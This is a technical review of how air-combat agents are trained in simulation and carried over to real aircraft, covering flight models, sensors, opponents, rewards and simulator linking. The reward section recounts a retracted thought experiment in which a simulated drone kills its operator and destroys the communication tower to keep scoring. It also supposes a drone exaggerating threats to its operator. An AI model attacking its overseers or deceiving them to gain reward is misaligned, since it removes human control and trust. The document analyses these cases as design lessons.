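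The developers traced one fault to timing. In early flights, the onboard software sent data to the policy 10 to 20 times a second, whereas training had used 40 to 50. In simulation, a conventional controller could bring this aircraft to 90 per cent of a commanded roll rate in a tenth of a second. At 10 updates a second, most of that response could be over before the policy received its next observation. An aircraft rolling at 2 radians per second turns 11 degrees between updates at that rate, compared with about 2 degrees at 50 updates a second. Delay on a network link can cause a similar problem.

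The developers call matching the two rates a key insight, but they did not report flying the same policy at both rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. They made the policy less sensitive to timing by varying the control rate between 40 and 50 Hz during training.

Another fault came from giving early policies the time since the engagement began as an input. In training, an engagement lasted at most 45 seconds. In flight, the policy ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the clock soon exceeded that limit and the behaviour became unpredictable. The developers removed the input, which had not helped the policy anyway.

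The violent turns after an intercept, described earlier, also came from a situation missing from training. Training had penalized the policy for losing sight of the target, which is behind the aircraft after the two pass. Those penalties would encourage a sharp turn to find the target again. Developers could let training episodes continue past the intercept, or have ordinary software take control at that point.

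The aerodynamic model was poor, but it caused none of these three faults. The developers later found a worse error in the physics. Their program did a calculation in fixed axes but included a term that belongs only in axes that turn with the aircraft. This made turning about twice as hard in training as it should have been, yet the policy still intercepted real targets.

This is good evidence that a rough flight model can be enough for some tasks, though a fighter is a harder case. The interceptor's rewards discouraged high angles of attack, and in a typical simulated engagement the policy stayed within 10 degrees, so it avoided the conditions where the flight model was least accurate. The physics error also made the simulated aircraft harder to turn than the real one, which may be easier for a policy to cope with than the opposite error. The developers flew no policy trained without randomisation,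 so their flights don't show how much randomisation helped.

### Control surfaces, stick or tactical goals

The interceptor's network could move the control surfaces itself because the airframe is naturally stable. If a gust lifts the nose, the tail tends to push it back down. The F-16 lacks this stability, and Search reports that an agent is unlikely to succeed at controlling the jet's surfaces directly.

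Even on the interceptor, the policy that learned every control swung the rudder back and forth, in simulation and in flight, so the aircraft yawed visibly. The developers tested several explanations and confirmed none. When they replaced the learned rudder control with a conventional damper in simulation, the interception rate did not fall significantly. Learned rudder control seems to have added little, even though the developers had to simulate more of the aircraft to make it possible.

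At the next level up, the agent gives the stick, rudder and throttle inputs that a pilot would, as Pope and colleagues' agent did. The flight control system now keeps the aircraft stable, but the policy still depends on how the airframe and that system respond together over fractions of a second.

The next level up is to command roll rate and load factor. On the X-62A, a Lockheed Martin module converts a load-factor command into a pitch rate, and lower layers of software calculate how far to move each control surface. Singletary and colleagues used this route for their safety system, with a human pilot flying. The overshoot example involves commands at this level, so some errors in the flight model can still cause problems even with an inner-loop controller.

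It does make many of them smaller, because it measures the result and corrects it. Suppose the real ailerons produce 30 per cent less roll than the model predicts. An agent that sets the aileron position directly will roll 30 per cent more slowly than it did in training. Now put in a simple controller that moves the ailerons in proportion to the difference between the commanded and actual roll rates. If K is the combined strength of the controller and the ailerons, the aircraft reaches a fraction

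K / (1 + K)

of the commanded rate. With K at 10, this is 0.91. Weaker ailerons reduce K to 7 and the fraction to 0.875, so the aircraft rolls only about 4 per cent more slowly. Most controllers also add up the remaining error over time and remove it. The protection ends when the ailerons reach their limit, which happens most often in violent manoeuvres.

Sun and Tan tested how well tactical commands, the highest of these levels, carry over from one aircraft to another. They trained a policy to give such commands using only a simulated F-16, then stopped its training and had it fly five types of fighter for 960 fights each against a scripted opponent. In half the tests, each type had a controller tuned to it. In the other half, every type had the F-16's controller. They repeated the tests with a second policy, trained on all five types.

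| Aircraft flown | F-16 policy, matched controller | F-16 policy, F-16 controller | Five-type policy, matched controller | Five-type policy, F-16 controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 33.5% | 0.8% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 77.1% | 0.3% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 47.1% | 44.7% |

Across the four aircraft types it had never flown, the F-16 policy won 45.5 per cent of its fights when each aircraft had a matched controller, and 13.2 per cent with the F-16's controller. The difference was clearest on the F-22, where the policy won 80 per cent of its fights with the matched controller and none with the F-16's. Tactics learned on one aircraft could therefore work on another, provided the controller carried out the policy's commands correctly on the new aircraft.

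Training on all five aircraft types raised the win rates in most cases, but did not make up for the wrong controller on the F/A-18 or the F-22. That policy had presumably trained only with matched controllers, and it might have performed better if Sun and Tan had also varied the controllers during training.

The win rates also reflect how good each aircraft is. The F-16 policy did better in the F-22 than in the F-16 it was trained on, and a scripted pilot also did best in the F-22. The drop in win rate between the two controllers is therefore a better measure than the win rate alone.

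All of this took place in simulation, using five JSBSim aircraft models with the same simplified missiles and radars, so anything JSBSim leaves out is missing from both training and testing. The experiment is old and only its totals survive, so nobody can check the individual fights or see how much the figures would change if the policies were trained again. Each matched controller was also tuned to a simulated aircraft. A real fighter's manufacturer has already tuned its controller in flight, which should help, but the agent's developers may know less about how that controller works.

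Pope and colleagues argue that higher-level commands limit what an agent can do and perhaps how well it can fight. Sun and Tan's policy can choose a new command only every 0.4 seconds, and it cannot command a particular roll or pull. These limits hardly matter during a missile's half-minute flight, but in a gunfight the agent might miss a chance to shoot that a stick-level policy would have taken.

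### When more fidelity helps

A team can often find out whether a detail matters before working to model it accurately. It can freeze a policy, change one feature of the simulator by a plausible amount, and fly the same fights again. If the policy starts to break the load limit when the response becomes second-order, the team needs flight data on that response. If a 30 per cent change in sideways force makes no difference, the team can put off measuring that force more accurately. The test should also add features that the simulator lacks, since changing only the existing numbers would never have produced the overshoot.

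Not every training fight needs the most detailed model. Molnar and colleagues designed their controller on the seven-equation model and then tested it on a high-fidelity one. A team could similarly start training a policy on a simpler, faster model, then use the slower simulator to find faults and finish the training. This fits with Search's preference for starting simple. However, the policy may first learn habits that it then has to unlearn, such as turning hard as if doing so lost no speed.

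A dogfighting agent that controls the stick needs a very accurate flight model most, because it flies near the aircraft's limits, reacts within fractions of a second and gains from every degree per second of turn. Its developers need good data at high angles of attack and an exact copy of the flight control software. A simpler flight model with the right turn rate, acceleration and fuel use may be enough for an agent that sends headings to a well-tuned controller during long-range combat. That agent's developers would probably gain more from better models of missiles and radars, which Sun and Tan list among the simplified parts of their simulator.

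## Sensors, opponents and rewards in the training scenarios

Even with a perfect flight model, an agent learns only from the fights its developers set up. They decide what it can observe, whom it fights, how each fight begins and what it is rewarded for. A bad choice can teach the agent habits that work only in the simulator.

### Perfect information and real sensors

In both the 2020 contest and the X-62A dogfights, the agents received their opponent's position and movement as data and never had to find the opponent with a sensor. Aviation Today reported that Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the contest's finals, called the winning agent's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that nobody has perfect information about both aircraft in real combat.

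With exact data, a policy also needs very little memory, because the latest observation contains nearly all the information it uses. With real sensors, it may have to use observations from several seconds ago to estimate where an opponent is now. Developers can use a network that keeps a running memory, or supply several recent observations at once. In the final version of the tunnel trials, Search gave the agent the last four sets of wall distances.

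A radar sends out pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after the next pulse has left, the radar can match it to the wrong pulse and place the target much too close. The greatest distance it can measure without this confusion is

R = c / (2f)

where c is the speed of light and f the number of pulses per second. The radar also measures how fast the target is approaching, from the change in the echo's frequency. The span of speeds it can tell apart is

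v = λf / 2

where λ is the wavelength. Sending more pulses per second widens the span of speeds but shortens the distance. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, 10,000 pulses a second give a limit of 15 kilometres and a span of 150 metres per second, and a jet 80 kilometres away appears to be at 5. Radars get round this by changing the pulse rate. At about 11,500 pulses a second the limit is 13 kilometres, and the same jet appears at 2. The shortest distance that fits both readings is 80 kilometres. With several jets and some noise, the radar can pair the readings wrongly and report an aircraft that does not exist.

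An infrared search and track sensor detects heat and emits no signal, so it does not give away the aircraft carrying it. It measures a target's direction but not its distance, which software has to estimate, for example from how the direction changes as the aircraft carrying the sensor manoeuvres. The sensor can also lose a target that stands out too little against the sky.

Simulated dropouts need to last for realistic lengths of time. If a sensor reports ten times a second and the simulator deletes each report independently with a probability of 10 per cent, a given three-second stretch will pass without a report only once in 10³⁰ times, so the policy will never practise it. A cloud can easily hide a target for that long, and two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour come a mile closer in that time.

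A radar warning receiver detects other aircraft's radar signals and warns of threats, sometimes wrongly. If four out of five warnings in combat are false, a policy that trained only with true ones may break off its attack five times for every real threat. A policy will learn to ignore the warnings if nearly all of them are false in training. Developers therefore need to simulate a realistic rate of false alarms, but an enemy can change that rate by jamming.

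The agent may not know its own position exactly either. Without GPS, an aircraft must rely on inertial navigation, which adds up the aircraft's measured movements and can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, according to Search. After an hour at that rate, two aircraft that had drifted in opposite directions would report the same target at positions 1.6 nautical miles apart. A team of agents that always shared exact positions in training might mistake it for two targets.

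### The HAVE HEAT flights

In April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT, the Air Force Test Pilot School flew an agent on the X-62A with data from a live infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod tracked a real T-38 training jet, and the agent used the pod's data to fly into an intercept position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

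The agent probably learned its behaviour in simulation, but the evidence is indirect. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives the Air Force's account but doesn't describe any training. Lockheed Martin credits Supermassive, which it calls an "AI agent generation capability". The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes Supermassive as a simulation engine that the company used in an earlier project, Have Remy, whose agents learned in simulation.

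Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin says what data the HAVE HEAT agent trained on. It could have been simulated infrared tracks, recordings from the pod, or exact positions with noise added. If the agent trained only on simulated tracks, success would be stronger evidence that simulated training carries over to real flight than if it trained on the pod's own recordings. Lockheed Martin says the agent received "targeting information", which suggests that the pod's software had already turned the infrared picture into a track.

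The number of failed attempts is also missing. Even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This assumes the 27 intercepts were independent, although all were against the same type of target. The flights show that an agent can work with real infrared data. However, neither account mentions decoys or attempts by the T-38 to escape, so the flights do not show how well the agent performs when an enemy tries to disrupt that data.

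The X-62A will receive a radar next. In 2024 the Air Force wanted a radar that machine-learning software could control directly and whose raw data the software could process, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). An agent that points the radar affects what it observes later, since looking at one aircraft may mean losing track of another. The agent's simulator has to reproduce what the radar misses as well as what it detects.

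### Scripts, self-play and leagues

The easiest opponents to build follow scripts. Sun and Tan supply several, including ones that fly straight, move at random, attack aggressively or keep their distance. A script responds the same way every time, so a policy can learn a trick that works only against that script. For example, if the script always turns away from a distant missile, the policy may learn to waste a missile just to make the opponent turn.

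Self-play gives the agent an opponent that improves along with it, but training can also cycle through the same tactics without making the agent any better. Suppose there are three tactics, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 80 per cent of fights, and two agents using the same tactic each win half. An agent that trains only against its latest version may move from A to C, then to B and back to A.

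Developers can prevent this by keeping past versions in a league and training against all of them. The mixture still matters, though. If 80 per cent of the league uses A and 10 per cent each use B and C, an agent that always uses C will win

0.8 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 71%

of its fights. An enemy who uses B will nevertheless beat it four times out of five. An agent that chose among the three tactics at random would win only half its fights in the league, but no opponent could expect to beat it more than half the time. Picking the agent with the highest league score would therefore mean picking the one that is easier to exploit.

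The usual remedy is to schedule more fights against opponents that beat the agent, but this works only for tactics that some member of the league has discovered. Members may also share weaknesses, because they usually fly the same simulated aircraft with the same missiles. Sun and Tan's simulator reduces this problem by letting developers give each aircraft its own flight model, weapons and radar, and pick aircraft types at random for each fight.

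Developers can measure overfitting by keeping some opponents out of training and using them only for the final test. The human pilot in the 2020 contest was such an opponent, so the winning agent had evidently learned something that worked outside its own training league, although the contest used the same simulator and gave the agent perfect information. Sun and Tan's experiment with five fighter types changed the aircraft that the policy flew but used a scripted opponent throughout, so it did not test for overfitting to opponents.

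Opponents held out of training lose their value as a test if a team repeatedly uses them to choose between versions of its agent, because those choices gradually fit the agent to them. The held-out opponents should also come from a different source, such as another company or a group of fighter pilots, because a past version from the same training league will probably behave much like the versions in training.

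A harsher test is to freeze the policy and train a new agent only to beat it, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. If the new agent soon wins most of its fights, the policy has a serious weakness. If it doesn't, the policy may still have a weakness that the new agent would have found with more training.

Human opponents would expose an agent to habits that no programmer thought to include. Aviation Today reported that General James Holmes, then head of Air Combat Command, suggested in 2020 that AI dogfighters be tried first in aggressor squadrons, which play the enemy in exercises. One contractor alone planned to fly more than 3,000 aggressor sorties a year. An agent in that role would fight many different pilots, and its developers would learn of a weakness, at little risk, each time a pilot beat it.

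### Starting conditions and coverage

If every training fight begins with two fully armed jets at the same height, the policy may get little practice at being low, slow and out of missiles. Developers can start some fights in that position, as Pope and colleagues started their shooting practice with one aircraft already in the other's gun zone.

Many teams use a curriculum, which starts with easy fights and moves to harder ones, so that an untrained policy can win some fights early on. Training on the harder fights can overwrite what the policy learned from the easy ones. Developers can mix some of the earlier fights back in and retest the policy on them.

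In Have Remy, Test Pilot School students worked with Lockheed Martin throughout 2025 on agents that evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes students taking part in the design as well as the testing. According to Aerospace America, the company built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomised scenarios, and the best moved up through simulators of increasing fidelity. At least five then flew the X-62A against simulated missiles, in about half a dozen flights.

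James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, hoped that real flight would fall within the range of variations used in training. The participants agreed that the agents' training had carried over to real flight, and Young Wu, a fighter pilot, said the agents mostly behaved as expected. The team has not published a comparison of simulated and flown paths, so the size of any difference is unknown.

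A simulator can cover hundreds of thousands of starting situations in a few days. Suppose a team varies eight features of the starting situation, such as distance, height, fuel and missiles left, and tries five values of each. There are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Ten five-minute fights for each combination would take about 326,000 hours of simulated flying. At the speed of Sun and Tan's faster simulator, 100 copies could finish one-against-one fights in about 31 hours. Four-against-four fights run at a third of that speed, so they would take nearly four days.

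With 20 features, there would be about 95 trillion combinations. No computer could try them all, so developers have to sample them, and a rare but dangerous combination may never come up. Even when it does, it may have little effect on training. If a situation makes up 1 per cent of the fights and the policy's win rate there is 40 points too low, its overall win rate falls by only 0.4 points. Reporting the results separately for each kind of situation would reveal the weakness.

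### Rewards and the behaviour they produce

The head-on gun attacks in the 2020 contest came from a scoring formula that based the reward only on distance and aim. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the two aircraft could collide. Benjamin Bell of Heron Systems said in a live question session, reported by Aviation Today, that the company's agent issued commands often enough to make "high aspect shots", which are shots at an opponent from near its front.

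The scoring formula shows why these attacks paid. If two jets close at 1,760 feet per second, the distance falls from 3,000 to 500 feet in 1.4 seconds. With perfect aim throughout, an agent would do this much damage:

1,250 ÷ 1,760 ≈ 0.71

An agent staying 1,500 feet behind its opponent does damage at a rate of 0.6 per second, so it needs about 1.2 seconds to do as much damage as the head-on attack. The formula therefore gives the two attacks almost equal value, although the head-on attack leaves less than 0.3 seconds to avoid a collision.

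Penalising forbidden head-on attacks does not always prevent them. Suppose an agent aims well enough to collect 60 per cent of the damage available in a head-on pass, while its opponent collects 30 per cent. The agent's net reward is about 0.21, so training will still favour the attack if the penalty is only 0.1. A penalty of 0.3 would discourage it, at least until the agent's aim improved. Counting any forbidden attack as a lost fight is safer.

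The right rule also depends on the agent's purpose. The ban protects pilots in practice fights, but a commander in a real war might accept the risk of collision for a cheap uncrewed jet. An agent trained for one setting may need a different reward for the other.

Rewards for intermediate progress can cause trouble too. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the total reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

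The reward terms include good position, speed, survival, missile hits and missiles evaded. If a developer gave 1 point for each missile evaded and 5 for winning, a policy could score more by drawing and evading six missiles than by winning quickly. Sun and Tan's software can display each term separately, which would help an engineer notice the problem.

For rewards based on position, there is a mathematical way to avoid such side effects. The developer chooses a function Φ that scores how good a position is, and adds

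γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step, where s is the old situation, s′ the new one and γ the discount. The agent gains points by improving its position and loses them when the position gets worse. If Φ is zero at the end of the fight, the discounted total depends only on the starting position, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best.

Even a sensible reward can produce surprising behaviour. Wang told Aerospace America that on one Have Remy flight the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A human pilot would normally bank left and pull. The project has not published its reward, so it is unclear whether the developers penalised such a manoeuvre. The manoeuvre might be acceptable in an uncrewed jet that could withstand it.

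The best-known story about a badly chosen reward for a military drone describes something that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in 2023. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator because it "got its points by killing that threat", according to Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* recounts that, after training taught the drone not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

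Hamilton then admitted misspeaking. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and Hamilton said the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how any agent behaves.

The reasoning in the story depends on several design choices. The simulator would have to let the drone attack its own operator and fire when no order arrived, and the reward would have to count strikes that the operator had forbidden. If only approved strikes earned points, the drone could earn no more after killing the operator. Under that reward, however, a drone that reported targets to the operator could gain by exaggerating the threat they posed.

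### DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR) addresses many of the difficulties that the earlier dogfights left out. DARPA announced it in November 2022, with an 18-month first phase worth $30 million and a 30-month second phase worth $40 million, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). The agents are to fight in teams beyond visual range, both attacking and defending against enemy aircraft. They are to fly first on crewed F-16s and later on uncrewed aircraft.

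DARPA's *AIR* divides the work into two parts. The first is building fast, accurate models that "capture uncertainty" and improve automatically as data arrives. The second is developing agents that can carry out tactics as a team when each aircraft has incomplete information and the enemy may use deception. Human experts give feedback on the agents' behaviour during development.

Modelling uncertainty about an enemy missile's range can change what a policy learns. Suppose the best estimate of that range is 40 kilometres, and the agent's own missile reaches 45. If the simulator always uses 40, the policy will learn that firing from 45 kilometres is completely safe. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 8 kilometres and the simulator draws a different range for each fight, the enemy can reach the agent at 45 kilometres in about 27 per cent of fights. The policy then has to balance that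 risk against the value of the shot. If better intelligence cuts the standard deviation to 3 kilometres, the risk falls to about 5 per cent.

This resembles domain randomisation, but the spread comes from data and shrinks as data accumulates. Developers can check the spread for their own equipment. If a radar model gives a 90 per cent range of values for a measurement, about 90 per cent of measurements in flight should fall inside it. They cannot easily check the spread for an enemy's missile, and if the missile's true range is 70 kilometres, training with the figures above will do little to prepare the agent for it.

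Several companies are working on these models. BAE Systems (2024) received a $4 million contract for the first phase and is using machine learning to model sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons, according to Design Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program*. Lockheed Martin has a similar 18-month project that also covers aircraft, Potomac Officers Club reported. EpiSci and PhysicsAI, which both supplied agents for the first X-62A dogfights, are developing software for fights with several aircraft on each side, according to Trimble's *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program*.

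Training a team is harder than training a single aircraft because it is difficult to tell how much each aircraft contributed to the result. One may draw the enemy's attention while another fires the missile that wins the fight. A common method gives the critic, the network that estimates future reward, information from every aircraft during training, while each policy receives only the information its own aircraft would have. The aircraft carry only the policies, so they do not need the critic's extra information in flight.

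The simulator must also leave the important decisions to the agents. By default, Sun and Tan's simulator chooses the target and the weapon whenever an agent decides to fire. A team trained that way would not learn to divide targets among its members, a large part of fighting as a team.

According to Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, programme manager Patrick Highland said the plan was to move AIR and its VENOM test aircraft from single-aircraft to multi-aircraft flights. HigherGov's *Advanced Aerospace Systems*, a summary of the defence budget, gives the longer-term goal as automating tactical tasks on crewed aircraft and allowing "minimal human oversight" of uncrewed ones. In July, DARPA gave no figures for how well the new models predict what happens in flight. Such figures would be the best early sign of whether the programme is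 working.

### A test of whether the scenarios were broad enough

A team could test the breadth of its scenarios by measuring how much the agent gains from more variety. Before training starts, a separate group would write 60 families of scenarios, each with its own combination of opponents, sensor faults, starting positions and team sizes. The group would give the developers 40 families and keep the other 20 secret.

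The developers would then train four policies on 5, 10, 20 and 40 families, with the same method and amount of computing, and test all four on the secret families. If the win rate there were still rising between 20 and 40 training families, the training would need more variety. If it had levelled off far below the win rate on the training families, the cause might be a missing sensor input, too little memory or a poor reward.

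Some fights are unwinnable, so a low score in one family does not prove that training missed something. For comparison, the group could train a specialist on each secret family alone. If the specialist wins 35 per cent of its fights and the general policy wins 33, the family is hard. If the specialist wins 80 per cent, the general policy lacks a skill it could have learned.

The scenarios would be broad enough for this kind of combat if the curve had levelled off and the general policy performed nearly as well as the specialist in every secret family. Even if it succeeded in all 20, it could still fail in up to 14 per cent of similar families, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The group that writes the secret families should include pilots and intelligence analysts who did not help design the training, because the developers' colleagues would probably leave out the same things the developers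 did.

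## Connecting simulators, flight hardware and live aircraft

Combat beyond visual range involves aircraft, radars, missiles, radio links and opponents, which different organisations usually model in separate programs. Sun and Tan put most of these into one program, but it models electronic warfare, communications, weather and terrain that blocks radar incompletely. IEEE (2010), the engineering association behind the main standard for linking simulators, writes that "no one simulation can solve all of the functional needs" of its users.

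Ownership and secrecy also keep the programs separate. A missile maker may share a working program but not the equations inside it. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2022) note in *ASA* that many military simulation tools are commercial products or restricted to particular countries, which is partly why the Brazilian Air Force built its own.

Co-simulation runs separate simulation programs together. This can make an agent's training more realistic, but the links between the programs add delays, and the agent may adapt to those instead of the delays in the real aircraft.

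### One step of a co-simulation

Suppose one program calculates the motion of the aircraft, another simulates a radar, and the agent runs in a third. Each has its own clock of simulated time, and a coordinator stops any of them from running ahead. *Xronos* (2022) describes how this works in one such system:

1. Each program finishes its calculations for the current moment, sends out the results and reports the time of its next event.
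2. The coordinator checks whether any other program could still send it data with an earlier time.
3. If none could, the coordinator sends a message that lets the program advance.
4. The program moves its clock forward, reads the new data and repeats the cycle.

The flight program sends position, velocity and attitude to the radar program, which turns them into a track, and the agent uses the track to choose a command. Every message carries the simulated time to which it applies. If the radar program is due to scan at 10.10 seconds but the flight program has only reached 10.08, the coordinator holds the radar program back until the flight program catches up. Otherwise the radar would detect an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second 5 metres behind its true position.

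If a message is late, the other programs wait. This slows the simulation without changing the result, which is fine for training. The method is unsuitable when the simulation includes a human pilot or a real aircraft, because neither can pause.

Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), an older standard, handles late messages differently. Every program runs in real time and broadcasts its state, and no coordinator holds it back. When data is late, the receiving program estimates the current position from the last known position x₀ and velocity v₀:

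x(t) = x₀ + v₀ (t − t₀)

This method, dead reckoning, assumes that the aircraft kept flying straight. If the aircraft is turning with a sideways acceleration of 5 g, the estimate is wrong by about 0.25 metres after a tenth of a second and 25 metres after one second.

*HLA Time Mgmt DIS* explains that DIS users accept some timing errors because people usually cannot notice errors of up to 100 milliseconds. An agent that acts fifty times a second makes five decisions in that time, and it may learn from details that a person would miss. For instance, when a fresh message arrives, the simulated opponent jumps from its estimated position to its true one. A policy could learn to treat the jump as a sign that the opponent is turning, and this sign would be missing in real flight.

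### The High Level Architecture

The US Department of Defense developed the High Level Architecture (HLA) in the 1990s so that simulators built for different purposes could work together. IEEE adopted it as a standard in 2000 and issued the current version in 2025. In HLA, each program is called a federate, and the group is called a federation. The federates exchange data through software called the run-time infrastructure, which also keeps events in the right order, according to *Efficient Co-simulator Integration with Application to Smart Grids* (2026).

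Each federation has a shared data model, the federation object model, which lists the kinds of object in the simulation, such as aircraft, and their attributes. It also lists the events federates can send each other, such as a missile launch. *Smart Grid Co-Simulation with MOSAIK and HLA* (2018) adds that each federate needs a description of the data it exchanges.

IEEE specifies the format of these data models but not their content, so two federates can follow the standard and still use the same field for different quantities. One might report height above sea level and the other height above the ground. An agent trained to stay at least 1,000 feet above the ground could then crash into a desert that lies 2,300 feet above sea level while its height reading was still well above the limit. Military federations often avoid such errors by starting from a ready-made data model for aircraft and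 vehicles.

*Time granularity impact on propagation of disruptions in a system-of-systems simulation* (2021) points out that HLA also leaves developers to decide how often federates exchange data. Two teams could therefore link the same simulators under HLA and train agents that expect new data at different rates. A mismatch in data rates caused trouble for the small interceptor.

### LEAD's standard and fast connections

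The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built a training system that offers both HLA and a faster connection. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which is meant to help create better computer-controlled opponents for pilots practising in simulators. LEAD has a lightweight air combat simulator, a gateway that passes the agent's commands to it, and an interpreter that calculates the agent's observations and rewards.

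With the HLA connection, these three parts are federates, and other simulators can join them from other computers. The fast connection is a simple network link that connects only LEAD's own parts, with a small set of custom messages and simpler timekeeping.

LEAD's data model for an aircraft includes both its true state and what its own systems perceive, and developers can give the agent either. This is convenient for experiments, but a single wrong setting could give the agent perfect information throughout training, which would probably inflate its scores.

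Strand and colleagues used the fast connection to train an agent to fly in formation. The agent completed 1,290 hours of simulated flight in 4 hours and 18 minutes on a six-core computer, which is 300 times real time. The simulation ran this fast partly because its physics was very simple, with no gravity or air pressure and only fixed limits on how sharply the aircraft could accelerate and turn.

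The simulator advanced in steps of a tenth of a second, so the training took about 46 million steps. If a standard connection added one millisecond to each step, the same training would take about 13 hours longer. *Efficient Coordination for Distributed Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) reports that HLA's frequent timing signals greatly increase network traffic, so some slowdown is likely. But Strand and colleagues did not compare the speed of their two connections, so the size of the slowdown in LEAD is unknown.

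The natural compromise is to train over the fast connection, then test over the standard one in a more detailed simulator. Strand and colleagues planned to do this, but by 2023 they had used HLA only to display their aircraft in other software. A year later, Gorton and colleagues still listed among the technical challenges the transfer of agents from the programs that train them to military simulators.

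### Moving agents into VR-Forces

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) made such a move in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*. They trained teams of simulated F-16s in their own simulation program, which used JSBSim for the flight physics. Each agent had three policies, for attacking, getting behind an opponent and escaping, and a fourth that chose among them. The agents won 80 per cent of their ten-a-side fights against opponents that switched at random between the same three behaviours.

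The team then connected the agents to VR-Forces, a tactical simulator that defence organisations use, so that people in a simulated cockpit could fly with or against them. The link uses DIS, not HLA. JSBSim can keep calculating the motion of the agent's aircraft and send the result to VR-Forces. Alternatively, VR-Forces can calculate the motion from the agent's commands, which tests the agent on a different flight model.

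Selmonaj and colleagues report no win rate in VR-Forces for either method, so their results don't show how much performance the agents lost in the move. They aimed to let people and agents fly together, and they showed that the connection works.

Testing the agents with both methods could separate the effect of the new flight model from that of the connection and new surroundings. Suppose the agents win 80 per cent of their fights in the training program, 74 per cent in VR-Forces with JSBSim still calculating the aircraft's motion, and 60 per cent when VR-Forces calculates it. If the opponents behaved the same way throughout, the connection and new surroundings would account for 6 points of the loss and the new flight model for 14. Without the middle test, the team might attribute all 20 points to the flight model.

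Selmonaj and colleagues are also building a version that trains agents inside VR-Forces, at about 10 steps a second. At that speed, one copy of a simulator would need 26 days to run the roughly 22.5 million steps that Sun and Tan used to train two-against-two teams. Sun and Tan's program ran fights of that size at 144 steps a second, a speed at which the same training would take less than two days. Running several copies at once would shorten this, but most training will probably still happen in light simulators.

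### A cheap first test of the gap

Moving a frozen policy to another simulator is much cheaper than flying it. About 300 fights in each simulator would usually be enough to detect a fall in the win rate from 80 to 70 per cent. At five minutes each, 300 fights take 25 hours on one computer in real time. Flying 300 fights with ten aircraft on each side would be impractical.

A policy that fails this test probably depends on some detail of its training simulator, and the team can look for that detail before any flight. But the new simulator may be less accurate than the training simulator, so a failure does not prove that the policy would fly badly.

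Passing the test proves less, because the two simulators may share the same errors. *FALCON-S* (2026) presents a simulator for aircraft flying close to the surface. Its developers tuned a controller in it, then had the controller fly an aircraft in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. They treat stable flight there only as qualitative evidence of robustness, not as numerical proof that their model is right.

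They also compared their flight model with JSBSim, with the effect of the nearby surface switched off, and found correlations of at least 0.999 for altitude and pitch rate. Correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not whether their values match, so it would still be perfect if one simulated aircraft always pitched twice as fast as the other. The controls also stayed fixed during the comparison, so it did not test how the aircraft responds to commands, which matters most to an agent.

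### How much a tenth of a second matters

Take the closest passes in the X-62A dogfights, which Edwards Air Force Base put at 2,000 feet and 1,200 miles per hour, and assume again that this was the closing speed. Suppose the agent's data was a tenth of a second old and the training simulator had no such delay:

1,200 miles per hour ≈ 536 metres per second

536 × 0.1 ≈ 54 metres

2,000 feet ≈ 610 metres

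The opponent would be 54 metres closer than the agent's data indicated, an error of 9 per cent of the separation. The effect on aim could be greater. An opponent crossing in front of the agent at 200 metres per second, 500 metres away, moves 20 metres in a tenth of a second. This changes its bearing by 2.3 degrees, enough to put a shot outside the 2-degree gun cone used in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

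A constant delay is easy to correct if the messages carry accurate time stamps, because software can estimate where the opponent is now. A varying delay without time stamps is worse because it distorts the opponent's apparent speed. If the delay shrinks by 10 milliseconds between two position reports that arrive 100 milliseconds apart, the opponent will seem to close about 10 per cent faster than it does.

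Delay can also destabilise the agent's own aircraft. Suppose the nose swings up and down four times a second and the agent pushes against each movement to damp it. A push that arrives more than about 0.06 seconds (a quarter of a cycle) late makes the swing larger.

Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, tested a learned policy on a 3.8-kilogram drone. The policy flew smoothly in simulation, but in the first real flights the drone swung so much, especially in pitch, that they had to halve the policy's commands to keep it in the air. They suspected that the simulated aircraft had too much natural damping and cut its pitch damping to a tenth of its original value, but this only partly helped.

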